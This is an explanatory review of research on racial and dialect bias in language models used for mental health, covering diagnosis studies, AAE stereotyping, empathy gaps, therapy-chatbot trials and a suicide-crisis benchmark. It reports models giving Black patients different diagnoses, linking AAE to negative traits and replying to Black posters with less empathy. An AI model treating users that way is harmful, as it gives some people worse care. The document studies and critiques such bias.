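*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families on 1,152 case descriptions that varied the patient's race, gender, age, wealth, English and type of neighbourhood. Half the cases clearly described anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whatever the patient's race.

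The other half were ambiguous. One described a patient who had lost weight and appetite and withdrawn from other people, but who denied being preoccupied with food or weight. In these cases, the models diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients and 24.8% of White patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 15.6% of Black patients and 25.4% of White patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients. The paper describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to get this diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio (6.09, 95% confidence interval 5.13 to 7.24). The percentage of Black patients diagnosed with depression was 2.5 times the percentage of White patients.

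If a model labels a patient with anorexia as depressed, the patient could miss urgent medical care. But the ambiguous cases had no correct answer, and depression is a reasonable diagnosis for the case above. The models' diagnoses differed by race, which counts as racial bias, but it isn't clear which group they diagnosed better.

The results also look very different for men and women. In 720 answers, the models never diagnosed depression in a White woman. Among men, they diagnosed it *less* often in Black patients than in White ones (odds ratio 0.48). Combining these results with the overall percentages gives approximate rates for each group.

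| Diagnosed with depression in ambiguous cases | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0% | about 91% |
| Men | about 50% | about 33% |
| All | 24.8% | 62% |

The higher overall rate for Black patients therefore comes entirely from women. It is hard to explain why ten different models would diagnose depression in half of White men and never in White women with the same symptoms. One possible reason is that McCalla and colleagues made the models name a single diagnosis, at a setting that strongly favours the most likely answer. A model with a 60 to 40 split in favour of depression for one patient and against it for another would then give opposite answers almost every time.

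Another possibility is that the wording of the cases differed by accident. McCalla and colleagues say the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, and they published all the cases, so other researchers can check. Until someone does, the 62% and 24.8% are weak evidence about how much race alone matters.

Pendse and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result from 97 psychiatric training cases, which they altered to suggest 39 gender and ethnic identities. They tested six models and examined the most accurate, GPT-4o, in detail. It gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, and its accuracy did not differ significantly by race. However, it diagnosed antisocial behaviour and cultural bereavement (grief at losing one's culture) only in patients of colour, and it used words like "disruptive" more often for Black men.

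Some of these patterns could be chance. If 30 of the 39 identities were people of colour, for example, a diagnosis that appeared only three times would go only to people of colour almost half the time. The difference in wording may matter more to someone using a chatbot, because a word like "disruptive" can make a user feel judged even when the diagnosis is right.

A much larger test covered emergency medicine, including decisions about mental health assessment. Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models made 1.7 million recommendations in total, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that these recommendations differed by race, income and housing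 without medical justification. The models also recommended mental health assessments too often for LGBTQIA+ patients, so bias can also lead to unnecessary care.

### Tests that found little or no difference

The most careful recent test found almost no racial bias, though it concerned pain, not psychiatry. In November 2026, Young and Matthews collected 58,080 answers from 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to offer opioids in 56 cases, 50 of which a clinician had written. Some versions of the cases stated the patient's race and sex, while others suggested them through a name.

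Young and Matthews compared each group with White men 1,386 times, and no difference was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In the clinician-written cases, all but one of 238 differences in pain ratings were at most a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients. The results for opioids were less precise, and in the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote themselves, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

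The test also showed that a single name can skew the results. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The model rated pain for the other White male name as it did for the other groups. If they had used only one name per group, Young and Matthews might have reported a racial difference.

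Recommendations varied far more by model than by race. In the clinician-written cases, one model recommended the higher opioid dose for 6% of White men and another recommended it for 93%.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reported a similar result when it compared the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash across racial groups. GPT-5 showed no significant differences when given only text. The other two models together showed four significant differences, all small. The study made 108 comparisons across the three models, so about five significant differences would be expected by chance.

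Tests of similar older models also disagreed, so even if newer models are less biased, that can't be the whole explanation for the conflicting results. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *All Too Human* (2024) reported that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients'. Young and Matthews cite another experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini, based on 40 real cases, that found no effect of race. A review of earlier research, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, also found mixed results in 11 studies of race. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented groups, while in another its diagnostic accuracy did not differ by race.

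The Beth Israel experiment is especially useful because it compared the models with human trainees, whom AI might assist. Both underrated Black patients' pain. False beliefs about race were more common in Gemini Pro (24%) than in the trainees (12%), but less common in GPT-4 (9%).

Race may matter most when a case leaves room for doubt. McCalla and colleagues found no racial difference in clear cases of anorexia, and in Bouguettaya's experiment, treatment plans, which usually involve more choice, varied more than diagnoses. In the pain test, the details of the case largely determined the ratings. Psychiatric cases are often ambiguous, so good results on pain offer only limited reassurance about psychiatry. None of the three psychiatric experiments tested GPT-5 or a later OpenAI model, so it is unclear whether newer models have improved.

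### How bias can enter a model

Aboujaoude thinks the models in his experiment picked up bias from their training data, according to a news item on LVD Health Center's website. Clinicians' mistakes can enter training data through medical records. *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders* covers people on Medicaid in Michigan who reported symptoms of these disorders during pregnancy or after giving birth. White patients were more than twice as likely as Black patients to receive a diagnosis. A model trained on these records would underestimate how common the disorders are among Black patients. General-purpose models learn mostly from other text, but they could pick up the same error from research papers based on such records.

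*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) examined Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. The feature that responded to mentions of Black identity also responded to stigmatising ideas. This shows that the models associate the two, but not that the association changes their advice.

Earlier evidence of this kind was weaker. *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models* examined word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how people use words. The mental health term closest to both "African American" and "English" was schizoaffective disorder, which resembles schizophrenia. The closest to "Black" was bipolar disorder, so the result is poor evidence of a particular stereotype.

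Different models may portray patients in similar ways. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), models answered questionnaires about depression, anxiety and alcohol as if they were people of a given race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Together, these details accounted for about 70% of the variation in average scores, while the choice of model accounted for only 1.5%. Switching to another chatbot might therefore not help much, although the 70% figure doesn't isolate the effect of race.

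After a model's initial training, companies ask people to rate its answers and train it to produce the kind they prefer. This can add bias or reduce it. McCalla and colleagues suggest that raters may reward stereotypes. Young and Matthews suggest instead that this training may make models more careful when someone states a patient's race. That would explain why the small differences in favour of Black patients were weaker when only a name suggested race. If they are right, tests that state race could miss bias that appears in ordinary conversations.

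A model can also treat Black patients worse when nothing in their notes indicates their race. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that nine leading models recommended less intensive care when medical notes contained stigmatising language. If clinicians use such language more often about Black patients, the models will recommend less intensive care for them, and a test that changes only the patient's race will not detect this disparity.

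### Sparse data and unequal variance

Models may also perform badly for Black patients because the training data includes too few of them. If 95% of the patients in the data are White, a model can score well overall and still do badly on the rest. Fields, Black and colleagues write that psychiatric research often includes too few Black participants (*Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare*, 2025). Low treatment rates make the problem worse, because people who never see a clinician don't appear in clinical records.

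Adding more Black patients to the training data may not be enough to close the gap in accuracy. Fields and colleagues cite research in which models trained only on data from Black people still made less accurate predictions for them than for White people. They propose that the cause is racial heteroscedasticity, meaning that outcomes vary more in one racial group than in another. In their view, Black Americans differ widely in their exposure to racism and its effects on their families over generations, so their mental health varies more.

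Suppose Black and White patients both average 10 points on a depression scale, but Black patients' scores spread more widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 5 points compared with 3 for White patients. A model that predicts 10 for everyone will be wrong by more than 5 points for about 32% of Black patients and 10% of White patients. Its average prediction is right for both groups, but it is much less useful for Black patients.

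Fields and colleagues argue that developers should measure stress from racism directly. In this example, the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 25 for Black patients and 9 for White patients. If stress from racism explained 16 of the 25, a model that included it would reduce the remaining standard deviation for Black patients from 5 to 3, and its predictions would be equally accurate for both groups.

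This is still a hypothesis, which Fields and colleagues illustrated with a diagram but did not test on patients. Unequal variance can't easily explain why a model would leave out medication or suggest guardianship for Black patients, because it makes predictions less accurate without pushing them in a particular direction. The hypothesis is more relevant to software that predicts a score or a risk than to a chatbot.

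Worse performance for Black patients is not inevitable. Cedars-Sinai describes models for postpartum depression that were more likely to identify the condition correctly in patients from racial minorities than in White patients.

### When race is clinically relevant

A model can answer a Black patient differently without being biased. If a Black woman says her panic attacks began after a colleague made racist remarks, a good answer would include questions about what happened and whether she still has to work with him, and might mention therapists experienced in treating racial stress. A model that ignored race would miss part of her problem, which is one reason Fields and colleagues oppose "race-blind" systems.

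Race can also indicate how likely an illness is. For example, sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, and a blood test can confirm it. Most psychiatric conditions, including schizophrenia, have no such test, and the statistics on who has them come partly from clinicians' judgements. A model that rated schizophrenia as more likely because a patient is Black could therefore be repeating past misdiagnoses.

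Gemini's advice about alcohol is harder to defend. The anxiety case was the same in every version, and race alone was no reason to emphasise drinking. Clinicians ask many patients with anxiety about alcohol, and a model could reasonably do the same, but it should then ask White patients too.

To measure both kinds of response, researchers could write one vignette in which a patient describes racism and another in which racism plays no part, then test the models on versions of each with a Black patient and a White patient. A good model would respond to the racism in the first vignette and give patients of both races equally good advice in the second.

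## How models respond to African American English and to descriptions of distress

Chatbot users who never state their race may still hint at it through their dialect. African American English (AAE) has its own grammatical rules. "He be walking to school" means that he usually walks there, and "she fun" leaves out the verb "is," which Standard American English (SAE) requires. *Finding A Voice* (2025), a paper on chatbots designed to use AAE, cites a 1999 estimate that 80% of African Americans speak it.

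Three studies from 2024 suggested that wording can put Black users at a disadvantage. Language models linked African American English (AAE) to insulting stereotypes, software for detecting depression worked poorly on Black people's Facebook posts, and GPT-4 replied with less empathy to people it classified as Black. Later tests also found prejudice against AAE in newer models, but they haven't shown that this prejudice leads to worse emotional support.

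### Dialect prejudice

A model shows dialect prejudice if it judges people more harshly because of the dialect they use. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested for it in 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. *Nature* published the study later that year.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as *A person who says "..." tends to be* and measured how likely the model was to continue with adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent". The two versions mean the same thing, so any difference in likelihood comes from the dialect.

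For each pair, Hofmann and colleagues divided the adjective's probability after the AAE version by its probability after the SAE version and took the logarithm. The score is the average over all pairs:

score = average of ln(probability after AAE ÷ probability after SAE)

Suppose there are only two pairs and the adjective is "lazy". In the first pair, its probability is 6% after AAE and 3% after SAE, so the ratio is 2 and the logarithm is 0.69. In the second, the probabilities are 3% and 4%, so the ratio is 0.75 and the logarithm is −0.29. The score is the average of the two logarithms, 0.20, which is equivalent to a ratio of about 1.22, so "lazy" is typically about 22% more likely after AAE. A score of zero would mean no association with either dialect.

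The score doesn't show how likely a model is to use the word. A rise in probability from 0.01% to 0.02% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a high score for "lazy" might still almost never use the word.

The adjectives with the highest scores were much more negative than the ones the same models produced when the prompt mentioned Black people directly.

| Model | Most associated with AAE | Most associated with Black people when the prompt stated race |
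|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

Training on people's ratings of a model's answers may explain this contrast. OpenAI used such training for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-3. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for Black people improved from −0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5, while those for AAE barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. A company that checks only what its model writes about race could therefore miss the model's negative associations with AAE.

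The models also linked AAE to less prestigious jobs. They associated it most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist. The link with prestige was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 alone, and the researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4.

In mock trials, the only evidence was a tweet that had nothing to do with a crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose tweet was in AAE and 62.1% of those whose tweet was in SAE. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life for 27.7% of defendants with AAE tweets and 22.8% of those with SAE tweets. These rates combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differed in meaning as well as dialect, so the tweets' topics could explain some of the gap. Hofmann and colleagues report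 that the two sets gave similar results overall.

### Signs of depression in Facebook posts

People with depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often than other people, which psychologists have taken as a sign that their attention turns inward. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether this holds for both Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 people, half of them Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Participants completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and shared their Facebook posts.

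White participants with more severe depression used "I" more. Black participants used "I" more than White participants overall, but their use did not vary with how depressed they were. Some negative themes, including self-criticism and worthlessness, were also associated with depression only in White participants.

Rai and colleagues then trained software to predict depression scores from the posts. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

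| Software trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The software trained on White participants' posts explained about 15% of the variation in depression among White participants but less than 2% among Black participants (based on squared correlations). With 434 people in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Training the software on Black participants' posts did not improve its predictions for them.

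Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, offers a simpler explanation. Facebook is public, and people who expect prejudice may share feelings of depression only in private. He adds that people might tell a chatbot more because they see it as less judgmental. One of the language models that Rai's team used was also trained only on books and Wikipedia, so newer models might do better.

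The questionnaire, the PHQ-9, could also be part of the problem. *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* reports that Ryan Boyd, a psychologist not involved in the study, said evidence is mounting that such questionnaires work less well for some groups, such as Black men. If the PHQ-9 measures depression less accurately in Black participants, no software could predict their scores well.

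The finding matters most for software that scans posts for signs of illness. A chatbot can ask users how they are sleeping, and it can interpret a statement like "I can't get out of bed" without counting pronouns. It might still miss depression that a user only hints at. De Freitas and his colleagues found that many apps respond more appropriately to explicit statements, such as wanting to cut oneself, than to vague ones, such as wanting to suffer. None of these studies tested whether Black users are more likely to be vague with a chatbot.

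### Empathy in GPT-4's replies

Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Relate*, ran a test closer to the way people use chatbots for support. They collected posts from mental health forums on Reddit and had GPT-4 reply to them. They also asked GPT-4 to guess each poster's race from cues such as a mention of knotless braids, a hairstyle popular among Black women. Separate software then scored the empathy of each reply.

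GPT-4's replies to posters it took to be Black were 2% to 15% less empathetic than its replies to White posters or to posters whose race it could not guess. The paper's abstract gives a range of 2% to 13% for the comparison with posters of unknown race. The size of the gap depended on the instructions and on which aspect of empathy the software scored. The gap for Asian posters was similar, at 5% to 17%.

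Telling GPT-4 to use information about race, gender or age left no significant gap, but telling it not to use that information did not remove the gap. The instruction to use the information had mixed results with GPT-3.5 and Mental-LLaMA, a model trained on mental health data. The comparison with White posters was imprecise because GPT-4 identified only 47 posters as White, compared with 253 as Black.

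Differences in what people were posting about may explain much of the gap. Someone who mentions being Black may be writing about racism at work, and GPT-4 might answer that with practical advice and less sympathy than it would offer after a break-up. To separate race from subject matter, Gabriel and colleagues took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's race and added details suggesting or stating that the writer was Black or White. The average empathy score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was about 0.50 for Black posters and 0.51 for White posters. An experiment with so few posts could miss a small bias, but it gives little support to the idea that race alone caused the original gap.

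In the real posts, replies from other Reddit users also scored about 11% lower for empathy when GPT-4 took the poster to be Black than when the poster was White. In the experiment with altered posts, GPT-4's replies to Black posters scored at least as high on average as replies written by paid volunteers. A Black user could therefore get less empathy from a chatbot than a White user does, but still more than they would get from an online forum.

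### Tests of newer models

Dialect prejudice has persisted in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits and generally scored the SAE versions higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones.

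Most differences were small or moderate when the models rated each tweet separately. Ratings of how articulate the tweet was differed by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, while ratings of determination differed negligibly. The differences were larger when the models saw both versions together. That matters for software that ranks job applicants, but a chatbot normally answers one person at a time, so the smaller differences are more relevant to emotional support.

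Some of the difference may also arise because the SAE translations are tidier than the original tweets, which could make them seem more articulate even to a reader who holds no stereotype about Black people. That explanation works less well for rudeness or laziness, and Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against non-standard writing did not account for the stereotypes in the older models.

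Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found a similar pattern in housing-related judgements. All ten models in the study associated AAE with more negative adjectives than SAE and treated Nigerian Pidgin even worse.

There has been less support for the idea that models' prejudice stays hidden when a prompt states race. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that every model produced unfavourable adjectives for African Americans even when the prompt named the group. Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the dialect of tweets often made models' ratings more biased.

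Models are trained on very little AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. It also reports that reward models, the software that scores a chatbot's answers during training, often score AAE lower. Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct the bias by training LLaMA to rate both versions of a tweet the same. This reduced the difference for about half of the traits and increased it for others.

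### Does dialect change health advice?

The largest recent test produced inconsistent results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. They signalled race through a name, a previous conversation, a direct statement or AAE. One AAE request for advice on whether to see a doctor included the words "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days."

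In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, Black users appeared to fare better with one signal of race and worse with another. AAE often gave a different result from the other signals, so a model that passes a test with typically Black names could still treat AAE speakers differently.

The models responded differently to AAE and SAE even when they didn't identify the user as Black. GPT-5.2 predicted that the user was Black for only 9.7% of AAE messages. OLMo2, one of the smaller models, never did, yet its answers to the two dialects differed more than those of the other two models.

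Neither the race the researchers signalled nor the race the model guessed significantly affected GPT-5.2's health answers. Reading level had a small effect, and GPT-5.2 was about half a percentage point less likely to answer yes when a message was one school grade simpler. The AAE messages had a lower reading level than the SAE ones. The models could answer the health questions only yes or no, so the test could not detect a colder tone or a worse explanation.

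Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and dialect can also affect what they find. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested six search systems on 112,165 answers from doctors to patients' questions. All six ranked the correct answer lower when the question was in AAE. A chatbot that uses only the first few results may therefore miss the correct answer.

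Tang and colleagues found this both with SAE questions that software had rewritten in AAE and with real AAE questions. Neither set is ideal. One rewritten question reads "how might can that renal functions be monitored", which few people would write in any dialect. Another program picked out the real AAE questions by their wording, so some may come from people who speak English as a second language.

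How patients describe an illness can affect a model's accuracy even when dialect isn't involved. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in the voice of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who used family traditions and metaphors. None of the retellings was in AAE. Across 12 small and medium-sized models, accuracy fell from 63.5% for the clinical version to 54.6% and 53.1% for the other two.

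In one case, the clinical version stated that a man with dementia had no hallucinations. In another version, he said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and most of the models chose a type of dementia that causes hallucinations. A chatbot could make a similar mistake with a depressed person who describes their mood through faith or family, although Singh and colleagues did not test such conversations. Their patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, so voice may not be the only cause of the errors.

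Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking closed only 14% of the gap, much as telling GPT-4 to ignore race did little in the Reddit study. Having the model rewrite the account as a clinical note and then answer from the note roughly halved the gap, from 9.8 to 4.7 percentage points, although the notes sometimes included invented details. A chatbot for emotional support would also need to keep the original message, because a clinical note leaves out much of what the person feels.

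### Understanding AAE without imitating it

A chatbot can recognise AAE and still answer in standard English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used 100 passages from recorded conversations between AAE speakers. With step-by-step reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash found on average 98% of the passages that contained a given feature of AAE, and 85% of its detections were correct. But when Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the next turn in these conversations, only 5% to 7.5% of their turns contained any of the five features the researchers checked for, compared with 14% of the speakers' own turns.

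De Timmerman and colleagues consider this unequal treatment and argue that models should adapt to the speaker without being told to, but Black users may not want that. The paper cites research in which AAE speakers rated text chatbots lower the more AAE the chatbots used, and another study in which African Americans felt alienated by AI writing tools both when the tools failed to recognise AAE and when they tried to imitate it. In *Towards conversational assistants for health applications* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT to write conversations between a patient who spoke AAE and a health educator who spoke standard English. ChatGPT sometimes had the educator speak AAE too, which the researchers warned could offend patients. For emotional support, a chatbot's ability to understand AAE probably matters more than its ability to write it.

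### From test results to harm

Dialect prejudice can harm someone seeking support only if they write to the chatbot in AAE, and none of these studies measured how often Black users do. AAE speakers may use more standard forms with strangers, so De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews in which a Black interviewer knew the speaker well. Some people may write to a chatbot as they would text a friend, and others as they would fill in a form.

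For the prejudice to affect mental health support, it also has to change the model's reply. Hofmann and colleagues had models complete a sentence about a stranger's character, which is a different task from replying to someone in distress. A model could associate AAE with laziness and still give everyone the same advice about insomnia. Or it could tell an AAE speaker to be more disciplined about bedtime while asking an SAE speaker what keeps them awake.

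Some differences between replies would matter much more than others. A user might not notice a reply that scores 5% lower on empathy, but a reply that leaves out a suggestion to see a doctor could delay treatment. Users can't see the replies other people would get, so a Black user could be satisfied with a chatbot that gives White users better advice.

A more direct test would start with AAE speakers writing about their own distress. Researchers could have other AAE speakers translate these messages into SAE, then send both versions to current chatbots many times and continue each conversation for several turns. Clinicians could judge the replies against a neutral summary of the problem, without knowing which dialect the user wrote in. If the replies differed, researchers could follow real users for several weeks to see whether the difference affected their symptoms or their decisions to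 seek care.

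## Whether chatbots help, and how they handle crises

In recent trials, people who used a chatbot ended up less depressed than people who received nothing, which is encouraging for anyone who can't get a therapist. But the trials were short, only some tested the general-purpose chatbots that most people use, and they provided almost no evidence about Black users. Tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users show that the best-known models usually detect the danger but often give incomplete help.

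### The Therabot trial

The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI appeared in *NEJM AI* in March 2025 (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). Researchers at Dartmouth College started building the chatbot, Therabot, in 2019 and trained it on therapy dialogues selected by experts. For the trial, they recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

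Over the eight weeks, average scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, fell by 7.9 points among Therabot users and 4.2 points in the waiting group, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The difference, 3.7 points, is the best estimate of Therabot's effect. Researchers usually count a fall of 5 points as a meaningful improvement for a patient, so the benefit is useful but modest. Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell more among Therabot users.

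Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported a 51% fall in depression symptoms among Therabot users, but that figure doesn't measure the chatbot's effect alone. If both groups started at about the same level, symptoms in the waiting group fell by about 27% without any chatbot. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway.

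Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. But the trial didn't assign anyone to a therapist, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients. In a letter in MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network objected that Therabot's developer had run the trial and that the control group received no treatment. Neither objection makes the result wrong, but an independent trial with a more demanding comparison would be more convincing.

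Staff also checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent about 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. The rate is low, but people who use a chatbot on their own have no staff to correct its replies.

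Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were not receiving other treatment, so the trial suggests that untreated people can benefit. It is less clear whether people who *cannot get* treatment would benefit as much. About 60% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and some of those without treatment may not have looked for it.

### Purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots

In a trial published in April 2026, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues randomly assigned adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no intervention. After three weeks, depression scores had fallen 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind than with no intervention, and 0.44 more with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression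 questionnaire, so even the benefit for depression is uncertain.

The similar results don't prove that ChatGPT is as good as a therapy app. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the benefit. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues told the ChatGPT group to use it three times a week as if it were a therapy chatbot, so someone who opens ChatGPT only after an argument may benefit less.

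A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, combined ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a moderate benefit for depression (0.40 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62) and essentially no benefit for anxiety. Only two of the ten chatbots generated their own replies, so the results apply mainly to older programs that follow scripts.

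It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. Therabot's follow-up ended at eight weeks, and Kuta's trial ended at three weeks.

Chatbots marketed for therapy don't necessarily give better answers than general-purpose ones. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) tested several therapy chatbots publicly available in the United States. The chatbots answered only about half of the questions appropriately, significantly worse than GPT-4o, the general-purpose model behind ChatGPT at the time. The one from a dedicated therapy platform did worst, at around 40%. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and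 colleagues (2026) write that researchers still poorly understand how purpose-built chatbots put safety into practice. Therabot's results therefore can't be assumed to apply to other therapy apps.

They apply even less to the chatbots people already use. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) was open to Americans who used either kind of chatbot for their mental health at least once a week, but all eight participants used general-purpose ones. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates the mismatch between the chatbots with the best evidence and those in common use.

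### Black participants in the trials

The Mental Elf reports that 53.3% of participants in the Therabot study were non-Hispanic White, which leaves about 98 people in all other groups combined. Neither The Mental Elf nor Dartmouth gives a separate result for Black participants.

Such a result would mean little anyway. Of the 210 participants, 142 had depression. If a fifth of these were Black, each arm of the trial would have included about 14 Black people with depression. The margin of error for Therabot's benefit in that group would be about 4.4 points either way, more than the 3.7-point benefit in the trial as a whole. The trial was therefore probably too small to show whether Therabot worked just as well for Black participants or didn't work for them at all.

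Kuta and colleagues also report their main results for all participants together. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 participants, of whom 21%, or about 38, were Black. But that trial studied the social effects of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, and did not test a treatment.

A trial of about 40 Black participants with depression per group could provide better evidence. If Therabot lowers Black users' scores by 3.7 points, a trial that size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing whether Black and White users benefit equally would take many more people, because researchers would be looking for a smaller difference between two uncertain estimates.

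### What chatbots do when a user is suicidal

Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (TIME, October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. It was almost certainly based on a test by the company Scale AI, which Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) describe in *DistressBench*. They tested 25 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

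Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also approved a list of things a good reply should do, averaging about ten items, and weighted the items by importance. Each model went through every conversation three times. Three AI judges checked its final reply against the list and decided by majority vote. In a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

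The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best met 88.4%. Models did much better at avoiding harm than at taking action.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
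| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The study's best-known figure is that models missed at least one step in directing the user to help in 35.3% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route to human help at any point, and 18% offered none in the final reply. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, wrongly took the 35.3% figure to mean that the models did not direct these users to a hotline.

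These figures imply that models never directed the user to help in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised the crisis, and did not do so in the final reply in about 6%. More often, the advice was generic or incomplete. For example, a reply might give a crisis number but skip a safety step that the clinician considered essential.

The 35.3% figure also leaves out conversations where recognition failed. The models met all of the clinician's criteria for recognising the crisis in 36,337 of about 53,500 conversations (68%). "Good at spotting distress" is a fair description of their average score, but they missed at least one criterion in nearly a third of conversations.

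A high score doesn't necessarily mean good care. Longer replies tended to score higher because they had room to cover more of the list. The top-scoring model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and someone in acute distress may not read that much. Adjusting for length moved the model from first to seventh. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

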